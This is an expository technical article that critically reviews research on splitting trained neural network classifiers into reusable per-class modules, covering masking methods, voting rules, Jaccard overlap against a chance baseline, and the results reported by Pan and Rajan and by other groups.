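# Splitting trained classifiers into reusable per-class modules

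## What it means to split a trained classifier into modules

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, usually an image, to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits or a hundred kinds of object. Engineers normally treat the trained network as a single piece. To remove a class or improve how well the network recognises one, they change the training data and train again. Since 2020 several groups, most of them in software engineering, have tried another approach, which their papers call decomposition or modularization. They look for the part of a trained network that recognises each class, cut it out as a module, and build new classifiers from the modules.

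Whether a trained classifier can be split into modules depends on how the network stores what it has learned. Training adjusts all of the network's parameters together, and the same parameter may serve many classes, so whether the classifier has separable parts at all is an empirical question. Calling a network "modular" does little to answer this, because the word has no single meaning. In their survey *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found no universally agreed definition across the fields that use it. The definitions share only the idea that a thing can be broken down into sub-entities, which may or may not overlap.

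### From an image to class scores

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces one number per class, called a score or logit. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) write the whole network as a function from inputs to C scores, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Most classifiers also apply softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results. The outputs are then positive, add up to 1, and can serve as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the predicted class.

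Within a layer, the calculation takes place in units, or neurons. A unit in a fully connected layer takes every output of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function f. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, give the formula for unit i, where **y**′ is the list of outputs from the previous layer:

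y_i = f(W_i · **y**′ + b_i)

Much of the work on splitting assumes that f is the ReLU function, f(z) = max(0, z). A unit whose sum is negative then outputs zero, which adds nothing to the next layer. For any one input, an engineer could delete all the units that output zero and get the same scores. However, a unit that outputs zero for one picture of a 7 may output a positive value for another.

Even small networks have many weights. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit gives 784 inputs. With one hidden layer of 49 units and ten outputs, the network has 784 × 49 + 49 × 10 = 38,906 weights, plus 59 biases. VGG16, a standard image network, has about 34 million parameters in the version that Ngo and colleagues use for small colour images.

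Image networks like VGG16 rely on convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The result is a feature map, which records how well each place in the image matches the kernel. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, point out that because the layer uses each weight at every position, removing a weight for one output removes it for all of them, unlike in a fully connected layer, where each weight belongs to one connection. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Modularizing while Training*, therefore keep or drop whole kernels.

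Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower a loss, which measures the gap between the output probabilities and the correct label. The usual loss does not encourage a network to use separate weights for each class.

### The borrowed software ideas

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small program into modules. The program takes lines of text, forms every circular shift of each line and lists the shifts alphabetically. The first division follows the flowchart, with modules for input, shifting, sorting and output, plus a controller. The second follows what Parnas called information hiding, where each module hides one design decision and exposes as little as possible of its inner workings. If programmers later change how the program packs characters in memory, they must alter every module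 in the first division but only one in the second.

Parnas also observed that both divisions work, and that the two programs could even be identical once assembled. The divisions differ in which parts a person can change, develop or understand separately. An observer therefore cannot judge how modular a program or a neural network is from the correctness of its output.

Dijkstra (1974) used the phrase "separation of concerns" in *On the Role of Scientific Thought* to mean studying one aspect of a problem while temporarily setting the others aside. Software engineers came to use "concern" for one function of a program, and in a classifier the concern is recognising one class. In *The Effective Arrangement of Logical Systems*, Dijkstra raised two hard questions that the phrase leaves unanswered: which concerns one should separate, and "After separation, how do they combine again?"

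Two more terms, cohesion and coupling, describe how good a division is. Cohesion is high when closely related code sits in a single module, and coupling is low when unrelated code sits in different modules. Qi and colleagues apply both terms to networks. They call a module cohesive if it uses mostly the same weights for every image of its class, and they say two modules have low coupling if they use mostly different weights.

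The analogy is weak because Parnas was advising designers, who choose the boundaries before they write the program. Someone who splits a trained network has to find boundaries that no designer put there. The same weights can serve several classes, which is known in the literature as tangling, and it is not obvious in advance how much of a network is tangled.

### Three uses for part of a network

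Pan and Rajan (2020) started this line of work with *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, which illustrates their proposal with three tasks.

- A developer has a network for the digits 0 to 9 but needs only 0 and 1. Can the developer extract those two parts and get a binary-digit classifier?
- Another developer has one network for the digits and another for the letters A to J, and wants a reader for base-12 numbers, whose digits are 0 to 9, A and B. Can parts of both networks make up the new one?
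- A network does well on every digit except 5. Can a better "5" from a second network take the place of the faulty one?

Pan and Rajan remark that these tasks would be trivial with ordinary source code, but with neural networks each one requires assembling a training set and training again. To fix the faulty 5, the developer may also have to change the network's structure to match the better one, which could make it less accurate on the other nine digits. The papers call the first two tasks reuse and the last one replacement.

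The tasks are not equally hard. When the modules for 0 and 1 come from the same digit network, that network has already been trained to tell 0 from 1. In the base-12 case, the digit network was trained without letters, so its module for 8 was never trained to reject a B.

The 2021 paper adds a real example. Google's photo app had tagged a Black woman as a gorilla, and the company responded by suppressing that label and the labels for other apes and monkeys. Pan and Rajan suggest, among other remedies, replacing the faulty gorilla module with one from a network that does not make the mistake, though they concede that such a network may not be available.

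### Modules, masks and votes

A module is a part of the original model that accepts the same input as the whole but answers only whether the input belongs to one class, its target class. A mask selects this part using a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each weight, unit or kernel. In *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021) write a module's weights in a layer as W ⊙ M, where W is the table of trained weights, M is a table of zeros and ones of the same shape, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A one in M keeps the trained weight unchanged, and a zero removes it. A mask over units is coarser, since dropping a unit drops all the weights into and out of it.

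A pure mask only deletes weights, but most methods also make other small changes. Kingetsu and colleagues add a small trained layer at the end, which turns the scores into a yes-or-no answer. Pan and Rajan delete some weights and change the values of others. They also merge the outputs for all the other classes into one by averaging the weights that lead to them, so the module for 5 has two outputs, "5" and "not 5".

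To classify something, one runs several modules side by side on the same input. This is the composed model. Pan and Rajan's voting rule has two parts:

1. If exactly one module answers yes, its class is the prediction.
2. If several modules answer yes, or none does, the prediction is the class whose module gives its own class the highest probability.

When each module has two softmax outputs, the prediction is always the class of the most confident module, the one with the highest probability for its target class. A module classifies an input as its target class when that probability exceeds one half, so if only one module does so, it also has the highest probability. Kingetsu and colleagues also choose the class with the highest confidence. This rule is reliable only if a confidence of 0.9 means the same thing in every module, which is doubtful when the modules come from different networks.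 Ngo and colleagues train a small extra layer to correct for this when they replace a module.

Running ten modules side by side takes about five times the original model's computation if each module keeps half of that model. If all the modules come from one network, an engineer can instead merge them and keep only one copy of each shared unit, so the merged model is never larger than the original.

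### Measuring a split

Composed accuracy is the share of test inputs that the composed model classifies correctly. The natural comparison is the original model's accuracy on the same inputs. When the modules cover only some of the classes, the studies often compare them instead with a network trained from scratch on those classes.

The retained fraction measures a module's size as the number of weights or units it keeps divided by the number in the original model. Qi and colleagues count kernels and call this fraction the kernel retention rate, while Ngo and colleagues count weights and call it module size.

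Overlap measures how far two modules consist of the same material. The usual formula is the Jaccard index. If A and B are the sets of units that the two modules keep, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of units that both keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. It is 0 for modules with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. Qi and colleagues use the same index for cohesion, but apply it to the sets of kernels that two images of the same class call on. There a high value is the desirable one.

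The papers also use the index to show how different a module is from the original model, as Pan and Rajan do in their 2021 study. For a pure mask, this adds no information about overlap between modules. Everything in the module is also in the original, so the intersection is the module, the union is the original, and the index is the fraction of the network retained. A value of 0.75 means that modules keep about three quarters of the network, but the index between two modules of that size could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

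Ngo and colleagues define "overlap" in yet another way, as the number of shared weights divided by the number of weights in the original model. This makes small modules look very separate. For a VGG16 trained to split cleanly, they report an average module size of 2.7% of the model's weights and an average overlap of 1.4%. Two modules with those values would each share about half of their weights with the other, and their Jaccard index would be about 1.4 / (2.7 + 2.7 − 1.4) = 0.35. Averages do not convert exactly, but the order of magnitude is right.

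The 2020 figures also need some care, because Pan and Rajan do not specify whether a weight missing from both modules counts as agreement. They put all the weights and biases of each module in a single list and compare the lists of two modules.

Kingetsu and colleagues designed their training loss to make modules share as many weights as possible, because modules with much in common merge into a smaller network. This is useful for building a compact classifier, but high overlap is evidence against the classifier having separable parts.

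### Why accuracy alone proves nothing

Suppose someone splits a ten-class network by making ten complete copies of it, one for each class, and copy k outputs only the score for class k. All ten copies compute the same ten scores, so the class with the highest output is always the one the original model would have predicted, and the composed accuracy equals the original accuracy. But the classes have not been separated, since the retained fraction and the overlap are both 1.

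This is not a far-fetched case. Lee and colleagues begin their own procedure this way, before any pruning, and note that the step does not alter behaviour. The baseline also survives the averaging step in Pan and Rajan's method. Let z_k be the score for class k, N the number of classes and S the sum of all N scores. Averaging gives the "not k" output of copy k the value (S − z_k)/(N − 1). The lead of "k" over "not k" is then

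z_k − (S − z_k)/(N − 1) = (N·z_k − S)/(N − 1)

N and S are the same in every copy, so the class with the largest z_k has the largest lead. The most confident copy again gives the original prediction.

Requiring small modules does not rule out using ten copies of the same model, because trained networks usually contain weights that can be removed with little harm. Deleting the same weights from every copy lowers the retained fraction, while accuracy barely changes and overlap stays at 1. This compresses the model, which is useful, but does not divide it by class. Lee and colleagues therefore require a split both to preserve the original model's predictions and to produce modules that are smaller than the original and sufficiently distinct from one another.

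### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 0.4 sounds like modest sharing. Whether it is depends on how much each module keeps, because large modules cannot avoid each other. The obvious yardstick is a pair of masks drawn at random. If each mask keeps every unit independently with probability p, a given unit is in both with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². In a large network the overlap will therefore be close to

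p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove the general result for two lists with different probabilities. They were studying bird species on islands, but the same mathematics applies here. They recommend subtracting the expected value from the observed index, so that a positive result means more sharing than expected by chance and a negative result means less.

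| Retained fraction p | Overlap of two random masks | Lowest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

When each module keeps half the network (p = 0.5), the chance value is one third, so an overlap of 0.4 is slightly more than random masks would give. When each keeps three quarters, an overlap that low is impossible. At p = 0.9 the index can hardly fall below its chance value, so it reflects almost nothing except the size of the modules. Random masks would make poor classifiers and serve only as a baseline for overlap, as the untouched copies do for accuracy.

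The formula assumes that modules keep the same fraction of weights in every layer, but real modules seldom do. Ngo and colleagues found that their modules shared nearly all their weights in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and textures, and almost none in the last. Such uneven masks overlap more than the formula gives, even when the weights within each layer are chosen at random. If two modules each keep 90% of one half of the network and 10% of the other, each keeps half overall, but their expected overlap is 0.41 / 0.59, or about 0.69, instead of the formula's one third. An overlap above p/(2 − p) may therefore mean only that all the modules rely on the same early layers. Overlap must be measured in each layer to tell whether the later ones divide by class.

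## Slicing a fully connected network by watching which units fire

The first method for splitting a trained classifier requires no further training. Pan and Rajan pass training images through the trained network, note which hidden units fire (output a value above zero), and edit the weights accordingly. If a unit doesn't fire on pictures of a 5, the module for 5 may work without it. The 2020 method works only for fully connected networks with ReLU units. It builds each module in three steps, which Pan and Rajan call concern identification, tangling identification and concern modularization.

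### The three steps

Concern identification starts from a full copy of the trained weights and processes up to 1,000 training images of the target class, one at a time. For each image, it computes every hidden unit's sum in the original network. If a unit does not fire, the procedure sets its bias and incoming weights to zero. It also zeroes the unit's outgoing weights, except in the last hidden layer. If the unit fires, the procedure moves its incoming weights towards zero. A positive weight becomes the smaller of its original and current values, and a negative weight becomes the larger of the two. Any weight that is still negative then becomes zero.

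Under these rules, a weight that reaches zero stays there, because the smaller of zero and a positive number is zero, as is the larger of zero and a negative number. A unit is therefore cut out if it fails to fire on even one of the 1,000 images. A unit that fires on all 1,000 keeps its positive incoming weights and loses its negative ones.

The same laboratory later relaxed the rule. Pan and Rajan's 2021 method for convolutional networks keeps a unit in a fully connected layer if it fires on at least some of the target images. The pseudocode in Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues (2022), *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement*, likewise removes a ReLU unit only if it never fires on the target class.

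The 2020 method also has a stopping rule to keep the module from becoming too sparse to work. The procedure is supposed to stop removing weights once no more than 10% of those between the last hidden layer and the output are non-zero. The prose description is a better guide for reimplementing this rule than the printed pseudocode, which sets the rule's flag to the value it already has and never zeroes the output-layer weights that the rule counts. Imtiaz and colleagues instead describe the 10% as the share of the network to remove before stopping.

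The module left after this step tends to predict the target class whatever the input. Pan and Rajan compare it to a program that has lost an if-statement and one of its branches, so the other branch always runs. To be useful, a module for 5 must also recognise that a 3 is not a 5.

Tangling identification therefore restores some weights, using images of the other classes. Whenever a hidden unit fires on one of these images, the procedure restores all the original weights into that unit. It also restores the weights into any output whose probability on that image exceeds a threshold, which is 0.0001 in the basic version. For a ten-class network, the basic version builds each module using 1,000 images of the module's own class and only one image of each of the other nine.

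The module still has ten outputs. Concern modularization averages the nine unwanted ones into a single "not this class" output. A more elaborate version first merges the units in the last hidden layer that connect only to unwanted outputs into one unit, averaging their weights too.

### A four-unit example

Take a network with hidden units h1 to h4 and classes A, B and C. Suppose that all the weights into the hidden units are positive and that negative biases keep some units silent, so the rule about negative weights never comes into play. The output scores are

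score A = 2·h1 + 2·h2 − 2·h3 + h4

score B = h2 + h3

score C = −h2 + 2·h3

The table follows four training images through the first two steps for the A module. Each cell in the last three columns lists the scores for A, B and C in that order.

| Image | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Original network | After concern identification | After tangling identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 7, 1, −1 | 6, 1, −1 | 6, 1, −1 |
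| Second A | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 6, 1, −1 | 6, 1, −1 | 6, 1, −1 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 4, 2 | 4, 2, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |
| C | 1, 0, 2, 0 | −2, 2, 4 | 2, 0, 0 | −2, 2, 4 |

The original network classifies all four images correctly. Concern identification removes h3, which does not fire on either A image, and h4, which does not fire on the second A image. With only h1 and h2 left, A has the highest score on every image, including those of B and C.

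The B image and the C image both make h3 fire, so tangling identification restores it. The module now has three of the four units, all except h4, and gives the right answer on all four images.

The last step sets the weights of the "not A" output to the average of the B and C weights, which is 1.5 for h3 and zero for the other units. The A images score 6 for "A" and 0 for "not A". The B image scores 0 and 3, and the C image scores −2 and 3. After softmax, the module gives A a probability of 0.998 on the A images, 0.05 on the B image and 0.007 on the C image.

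Suppose the modules for B and C use the first A image as their one example of class A. Both then keep all four hidden units, while the A module keeps 75% of them. On the B image, the modules for A, B and C give their own classes probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.50, so the composed model correctly predicts B. It classifies all four images correctly, but the modules still share most of their units. The overlap is 0.75 between A and each of the others, and 1 between B and C.

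Oddly, the A module in the example is the only one without unit h4, which fires only on an image of A. This follows from the rules as printed, under which a finished module lacks a hidden unit only if the unit was silent on at least one target image and on every sampled image of the other classes. The method restores the weights of a unit that detects another class as soon as a sampled image makes it fire. The module for 5 will therefore contain much of what the network uses to recognise a 3 or an 8, since it has to reject those digits. Larger networks have more units that no sampled image activates, so their modules can differ more than these three do.

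### The test on sixteen networks

Pan and Rajan trained 16 networks, one for each combination of four datasets and four depths, ranging from one to four hidden layers of 49 units each. MNIST contains handwritten digits, FMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters. EMNIST contains handwritten letters, but they used only A to J, so every network has ten classes. The original models' test accuracy ranges from 76.02% to 98.47%.

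Pan and Rajan tried four versions of tangling identification. The problem resembles one-against-all classification, in which a classifier distinguishes one class from all the rest, and some of the versions use remedies from that field. They then used the most accurate version with both forms of concern modularization.

- TI-I (imbalance) is the basic version, with 1,000 target images and one image of each other class.
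- TI-PN (punish negative examples) uses about as many images of the other classes as of the target class, and removes more of the weights into the other outputs.
- TI-HP (higher priority to negative examples) also balances the images, but swaps the order of the first two steps.
- TI-SNE (strong negative edges) raises the threshold for restoring output weights from 0.0001 to 0.5, so that only an output the network favours gets its weights back.
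- CM-C (channeling) takes the TI-SNE modules and merges the nine other outputs.
- CM-RIE (remove irrelevant edges) merges the irrelevant hidden units first and then the outputs.

The averages below come from the results for the individual networks. Overlap is the Jaccard index between modules.

| Version | Mean composed accuracy | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 89.26% | – |
| TI-I | 83.58% | 0.56 |
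| TI-PN | 45.11% | 0.56 |
| TI-HP | 22.93% | 0.09 |
| TI-SNE | 88.97% | 0.57 |
| CM-C | 88.94% | 0.55 |
| CM-RIE | 89.25% | 0.55 |

Pan and Rajan give only one figure for how much of the network each module keeps. For CM-RIE, in the nine networks where splitting did not reduce accuracy, an average of 33.79% of a module's weights are zero, so the modules keep about two thirds of the network.

They carry forward the CM-RIE version, and their main result is its average accuracy loss of 0.01 percentage points. The average is this small because one network's gain cancels nearly all the losses. In 13 of the 16 networks, composed accuracy is within 0.16 points of the original. Two MNIST networks lose more, 1.57 and 2.14 points, while the EMNIST network with four hidden layers gains 3.45, going from 91.88% to 95.33%. Without that EMNIST network, the mean loss is about 0.24 points.

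That gain of 276 correct answers on 8,000 test images is strange. It puts the composed model well above all four original EMNIST networks, the best of which reaches 92.27%. It appears only when the procedure merges the irrelevant hidden units. CM-C, which does not merge them, scores 91.89% on the same network. Pan and Rajan do not explain why averaging a few units helps so much here but has no comparable effect on the other EMNIST networks.

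A loss of 0.24 points is still small, and the median loss is zero with or without that network. The laboratory's retrospective, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), says the 2020 paper showed that decomposition is possible, with modules that match the original's accuracy. The 2020 paper won a distinguished paper award from ACM SIGSOFT, a professional society for software engineers. The accuracy claim holds for most of the 16 networks. But ten unmodified copies of each network would have lost no accuracy, so whether this counts as decomposition depends on how different the modules are.

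### How separate the modules are

The CM-RIE modules overlap by 0.40 to 0.75, depending on the network. The descriptions leave two doubts about what these values measure, which are worth checking before comparing the values with chance.

The TI-HP results imply that a weight missing from both modules does not count as agreement. For any given weight, at least two of any three modules must match, because each module either has the weight or lacks it. If shared absences counted, the average over all pairs could therefore never fall below one third, yet TI-HP averages 0.01 in five networks.

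The other doubt is whether the index compares modules with each other. The 2020 paper says it does, but the laboratory's later papers cite it as precedent for comparing each module with the original model. In that case, the index would be the fraction of weights each module keeps. But in the nine networks that lost no accuracy, the modules keep about 66% of the weights, while the index averages 0.56. This gap suggests that the 2020 paper describes its own measure correctly.

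Two random masks that each keep 66% of the weights would overlap by about 0.49. The observed overlap between two modules from the same network is slightly higher, at 0.56. This excess may not mean much, because retained fractions probably differ between networks and between layers, and both kinds of variation raise the overlap expected by chance. There is certainly no sign that modules overlap less than expected by chance, as they would if each class had its own part of the network.

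The index also barely reflects the later layers, because most of the weights lead from the pixels to the first hidden layer. These make up 98.7% of the weights in a network with one hidden layer and still 83% in a network with four. The output layer has only 490 weights, so a module could lose all of them and the index would barely change.

The comparison between TI-PN and TI-SNE suggests that this matters in practice. Their overlaps are within 0.02 of each other in every network, but TI-PN has a mean accuracy of 45% and TI-SNE 89%. On the MNIST network with two hidden layers, TI-PN scores 6.19%, which is worse than guessing, at an overlap of 0.64, while TI-SNE scores 96.83% at 0.65. The gap most likely comes from how the two versions treat the output weights. TI-SNE also beats TI-I by almost 30 points on the EMNIST network with three hidden layers, and the main change Pan and Rajan describe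 between those two versions is a higher threshold for restoring output weights. Sharing many weights is therefore not enough to make modules work, and the index leaves out the output layer, where they seem most fragile.

### Why the almost disjoint modules failed

TI-HP is the only version that produced modules with little in common. In 14 of the 16 networks, the overlap is between 0.01 and 0.14. Composed accuracy in those 14 averages 13%, compared with about 10% for guessing. In the other two, the MNIST and EMNIST networks with three hidden layers, accuracy is 96.27% and 83.84%, but the overlap is 0.45 and 0.54, about the same as with the other versions. No network in the whole test combined low overlap with high accuracy.

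Because of how TI-HP works, I think this result is only weak evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and separation is a property of the trained networks. The networks would cause the trade-off if their classes shared weights, so that separating the modules destroyed them.

 Pan and Rajan themselves blame the order of the steps. TI-HP processes the images of the other classes first and the target images last, so the last step removes or alters the weights that a module needs for rejecting other classes. (Their description of the method gives the opposite order in words, but the line numbers it cites agree with the results section.)

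The printed algorithm implies an even simpler explanation. The procedure starts from an intact copy of the network, and tangling identification can only restore original weights, so it has nothing to restore if it runs first. Concern identification then cuts the network down, and nothing is restored afterward. TI-HP therefore produces the same modules as concern identification alone, and these tend to assign every input to their own class. In the four-unit example, the A module would keep only h1 and h2 and label every image A. When all ten modules claim an input, the composed model has to choose between ten confidence values that no longer mean much. The two networks that avoided this problem may be ones where the limit on sparsity took effect, though Pan and Rajan say only that some of the weights for the other classes remained.

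The low overlap also does not show that TI-HP found a separate part for each class. Ten modules with almost nothing in common can each keep only about a tenth of the weights, on average. Random masks that each keep 2% of the weights would overlap by just 0.01. The TI-HP modules may look distinct mainly because they keep so few weights, and Pan and Rajan do not report their size. Lee and colleagues also point out that a division can produce different modules and still get the classes wrong.

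Kingetsu and colleagues provide better evidence on whether small, distinct modules can work. They used the same network design, with one hidden layer of 49 units, on MNIST. They searched for each mask by training and let each module keep 10% of the weights. Without their added pressure to share weights, two modules together used 17.5% of the network, so they had 2.5% in common. That is an overlap of about 0.14, compared with 0.05 for random masks of that size. Single modules trained without that pressure averaged about 99% accuracy on their own yes-or-no questions. So a network of this kind can yield small modules that share little and still recognise their classes, although the firing rule did not produce them.

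This does not prove that the parts existed before the search. Kingetsu and colleagues train both the mask and a small extra layer, and they cite earlier work in which a trained mask made a useful classifier out of random weights. They report the accuracy of all ten modules combined only for the version that rewards sharing, so it is unclear how well ten low-overlap modules would work together.

The 2020 method is also limited because it looks only for parts made of whole units. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested whether a network can have separable parts that are not sets of units in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. From the 11 cognitive tasks their recurrent networks were trained on, they picked two with no computation in common. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must report the stronger of two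 stimuli. They then looked for two parts, one for each task, where removing either part harms its own task and spares the other, and scored how cleanly this worked.

In networks with tanh activations, which vary smoothly between −1 and 1, dividing up the units gave a score of 0.00, and searching for a better division raised it to 0.08. Saha and colleagues reached 0.37 by allowing each part to be a set of directions in the units' joint activity, so that one unit could contribute to both parts. Dropping the requirement that the directions be at right angles raised the score to 0.47. A method that keeps or drops whole units would have found little or nothing in these networks.

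The result only partly carries over to Pan and Rajan's classifiers. With softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, dividing up the units already scored 0.59, against 0.70 for the most flexible method, so dividing a ReLU network by units may be reasonable. But Saha and colleagues chose two tasks that have nothing in common, whereas the digits 3 and 8 share most of their strokes.

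## Extending the slicing to convolutional and recurrent networks

The 2020 method switches off a hidden unit by zeroing its incoming weights, which is safe only if no other unit uses them. Convolutional and recurrent networks reuse the same weights across the positions of an image or the steps of a sequence. In its next two papers, the laboratory keeps the three-step scheme but looks for ways to remove a unit whose weights other units still need.

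### Why deleting weights fails in a convolutional layer

Take a strip of four pixels, x1 to x4, and a kernel with two weights, w1 = 1 and w2 = −1. Sliding the kernel along the strip gives three outputs:

y1 = w1·x1 + w2·x2

y2 = w1·x2 + w2·x3

y3 = w1·x3 + w2·x4

Each output is positive where the strip gets darker from left to right. Suppose the training images of class A are (5, 2, 1, 1) and (4, 1, 1, 2). The outputs are then (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1), so y3 never fires on class A. Zeroing the weights into y3 would remove it, but all three outputs share the layer's only two weights, w1 and w2. The other two outputs would therefore disappear too, including y1, which fires on both images.

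Pan and Rajan leave the kernel unchanged and give each class a list of output positions to ignore. They start the list with every position whose output is zero or less on the first training image of the class. They then remove any position whose output is positive on a later image of the class, which leaves only y3 in the example. Next, they run a limited number of images from the other classes so that the module also learns what to reject. The finished module computes the whole layer and then sets the listed positions to zero.

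In his 2022 dissertation, *Decomposing deep learning models into modules*, Pan calls this "unsharing" the weights. One can picture a convolutional layer as a much larger layer in which every position has its own copy of the kernel, and the list as deleting some of the copies. Sixteen 3 by 3 kernels applied to a 32 by 32 colour image have 432 weights, but with a separate copy for each position there would be 442,368.

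The list therefore masks units, counting each position in each feature map as a unit, but not weights. Each module still contains every kernel of the original model, so any two modules have identical convolutional weights, however different their lists are. The method can separate only the positions and feature maps in which each class produces activity.

It also makes the modules slow. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, ran Pan and Rajan's published code on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The original model classified the test images in 2.2 seconds. The ten modules took 4,542.6 seconds, about 2,065 times as long (the paper prints this ratio as a percentage). Running ten full-sized modules one after another accounts for a factor of ten, and Qi and colleagues attribute the rest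 to the extra work of looking up positions and setting them to zero. A better implementation could presumably avoid most of this, but each module would still be as large as the original model.

### Tracing unneeded units backwards

After merging the unwanted outputs into one, Pan and Rajan look for units that only recognise the other classes. They start at the output and work towards the image, a procedure they call backtracking. In the fully connected layers, they look for units with strong connections to the merged "not this class" output, using a threshold of 0.5 on the weights. They remove a unit in an earlier layer if it feeds only units they have already removed.

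The fully connected part of an image network first flattens the last feature maps into a single list of numbers. If a convolutional layer comes just before flattening, each number corresponds to one position, and the method adds that position to the class's list. If a pooling layer comes just before, each number summarises an X × X square of positions, so dropping one number means dropping X² positions. If a merge layer comes just before, adding the outputs of two convolutional layers, the method updates the lists for both convolutional layers.

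Slicing further back through the convolutional layers is harder because each input position contributes to several outputs. The method numbers the input positions, records which outputs each one feeds, and drops an input only if all of those outputs are already on the list. In the four-pixel example, x4 can be dropped because it feeds only y3, but x3 has to stay because it also feeds y2. Inputs in real layers seldom meet this condition. With 3 by 3 kernels and 16 feature maps, an input position away from the edge can feed 144 outputs, and it has to stay if any of them is active.

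Pan and Rajan's prose and pseudocode give different tests for removing units from the last hidden layer, so anyone reimplementing the method should check this step. In the prose, they remove units that contribute strongly to the "not this class" output. The pseudocode selects units whose weight into that output is −0.5 or lower and whose weight into the target class is 0.5 or higher. Those units are evidence for the target class, so removing them should damage the module.

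### Results on nine image networks

Pan and Rajan tested the method on residual networks, or ResNets, whose shortcuts carry values past some layers. They trained versions with 21, 33 and 57 convolutional layers, called ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-56. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images but 100 classes, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

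All nine networks lack batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales values to stabilize training. Pan and Rajan left it out to save time, reasoning that it plays no part in prediction, but a finished network still applies the rescaling, with fixed constants. An engineer can fold those constants into the kernels, so batch normalization need not be a serious obstacle, though Pan and Rajan did not test this. Kingetsu and colleagues included convolutional networks with batch normalization when they tested trained masks.

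The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the most confident module is the right one. The index is for the version that backtracks to the last convolutional layer.

| Network | Original model | Composed, no backtracking | Composed, with backtracking | Jaccard index with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 89.0% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 86.3% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 0.51 |
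| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 87.7% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 50.0% | 48.6% | 49.0% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | 47.8% | 41.4% | 42.7% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 48.0% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 0.69 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-20 | 34.4% | 28.8% | 33.0% | 0.43 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-32 | 31.2% | 20.8% | 29.4% | 0.71 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-56 | 33.6% | 29.8% | 31.0% | 0.30 |

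The mean loss is 4.13 points without backtracking and 2.38 points with it, and the average index is about 0.55 in both cases. Backtracking all the way to the input gives a mean loss of 2.43 points and leaves every index unchanged, which is consistent with the difficulty of finding inputs that feed only dropped outputs.

Splitting reduced accuracy in every network, unlike in the 2020 experiments, where the median loss was zero. The shortcuts may be part of the reason. In a network where ReLU follows every convolutional layer, setting the listed positions to zero would change nothing for the target images that produced the list, because ReLU already turns those outputs into zeros. In a ResNet, some convolutional outputs are added to the value from a shortcut before ReLU is applied. If the shortcut carries 5 and the convolution gives −3, the original model passes on 2, but a module that has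 replaced the −3 with zero passes on 5. The algorithm as printed counts any convolutional output of zero or less as inactive, even in layers that lead into an addition, so it can distort a module's values even for the images used to build it.

The original models are also weak on the harder datasets, averaging 48.6% on CIFAR-100 and 33.1% on the ImageNet subset, so a small loss in points can be a sizeable share of the correct answers. ResNet-56 loses only 2.6 points on the ImageNet subset, but that is 8% of the images it had classified correctly. Low accuracy also hides changes in behaviour, because when the original model is wrong about two images in three, the modules can give different wrong answers to many of them without lowering accuracy. Lee and colleagues object more generally that studies of this kind judge a split mainly by test accuracy, which does not guarantee that the composed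 model behaves like the original.

### What the index measures

Pan and Rajan treat a lower index as a sign of better decomposition, and conclude from an average of about 0.54 that the modules differ significantly from the model. But because they compare each module with the original model, the index is essentially the fraction of the model that the module retains, and it does not show whether different classes use different units. They also do not specify what the index counts in a convolutional layer. The method deletes no weights there, so the index cannot count weights alone and most likely counts positions.

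The effect of backtracking on the index is unclear because the paper's two versions report different results. In the version tabulated above, backtracking to the last convolutional layer lowers the index by at most 0.01 and never raises it. In the second version, it raises the index from 0.50 to 0.63 and reduces the mean loss from 3.46 points to the 1.77 quoted in the abstract. The other results are broadly similar. The worst CIFAR-10 network drops from 86.3% to 79.5% in one version and from 85.3% to 78.6% in the other. The original networks average about 33% on ImageNet in both versions and about 46% on CIFAR-100 in the second.

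The rise comes entirely from the three ImageNet networks, so their index must go up by about 0.4 on average. Backtracking as described cannot cause this, since it only adds positions to the lists of what to ignore. More likely, the modules in the two columns come from separate runs, perhaps with different sample images, or one column contains an error. If the modules with backtracking were that much larger, their size alone could explain the better accuracy, and the comparison would be weak evidence about the effect of backtracking.

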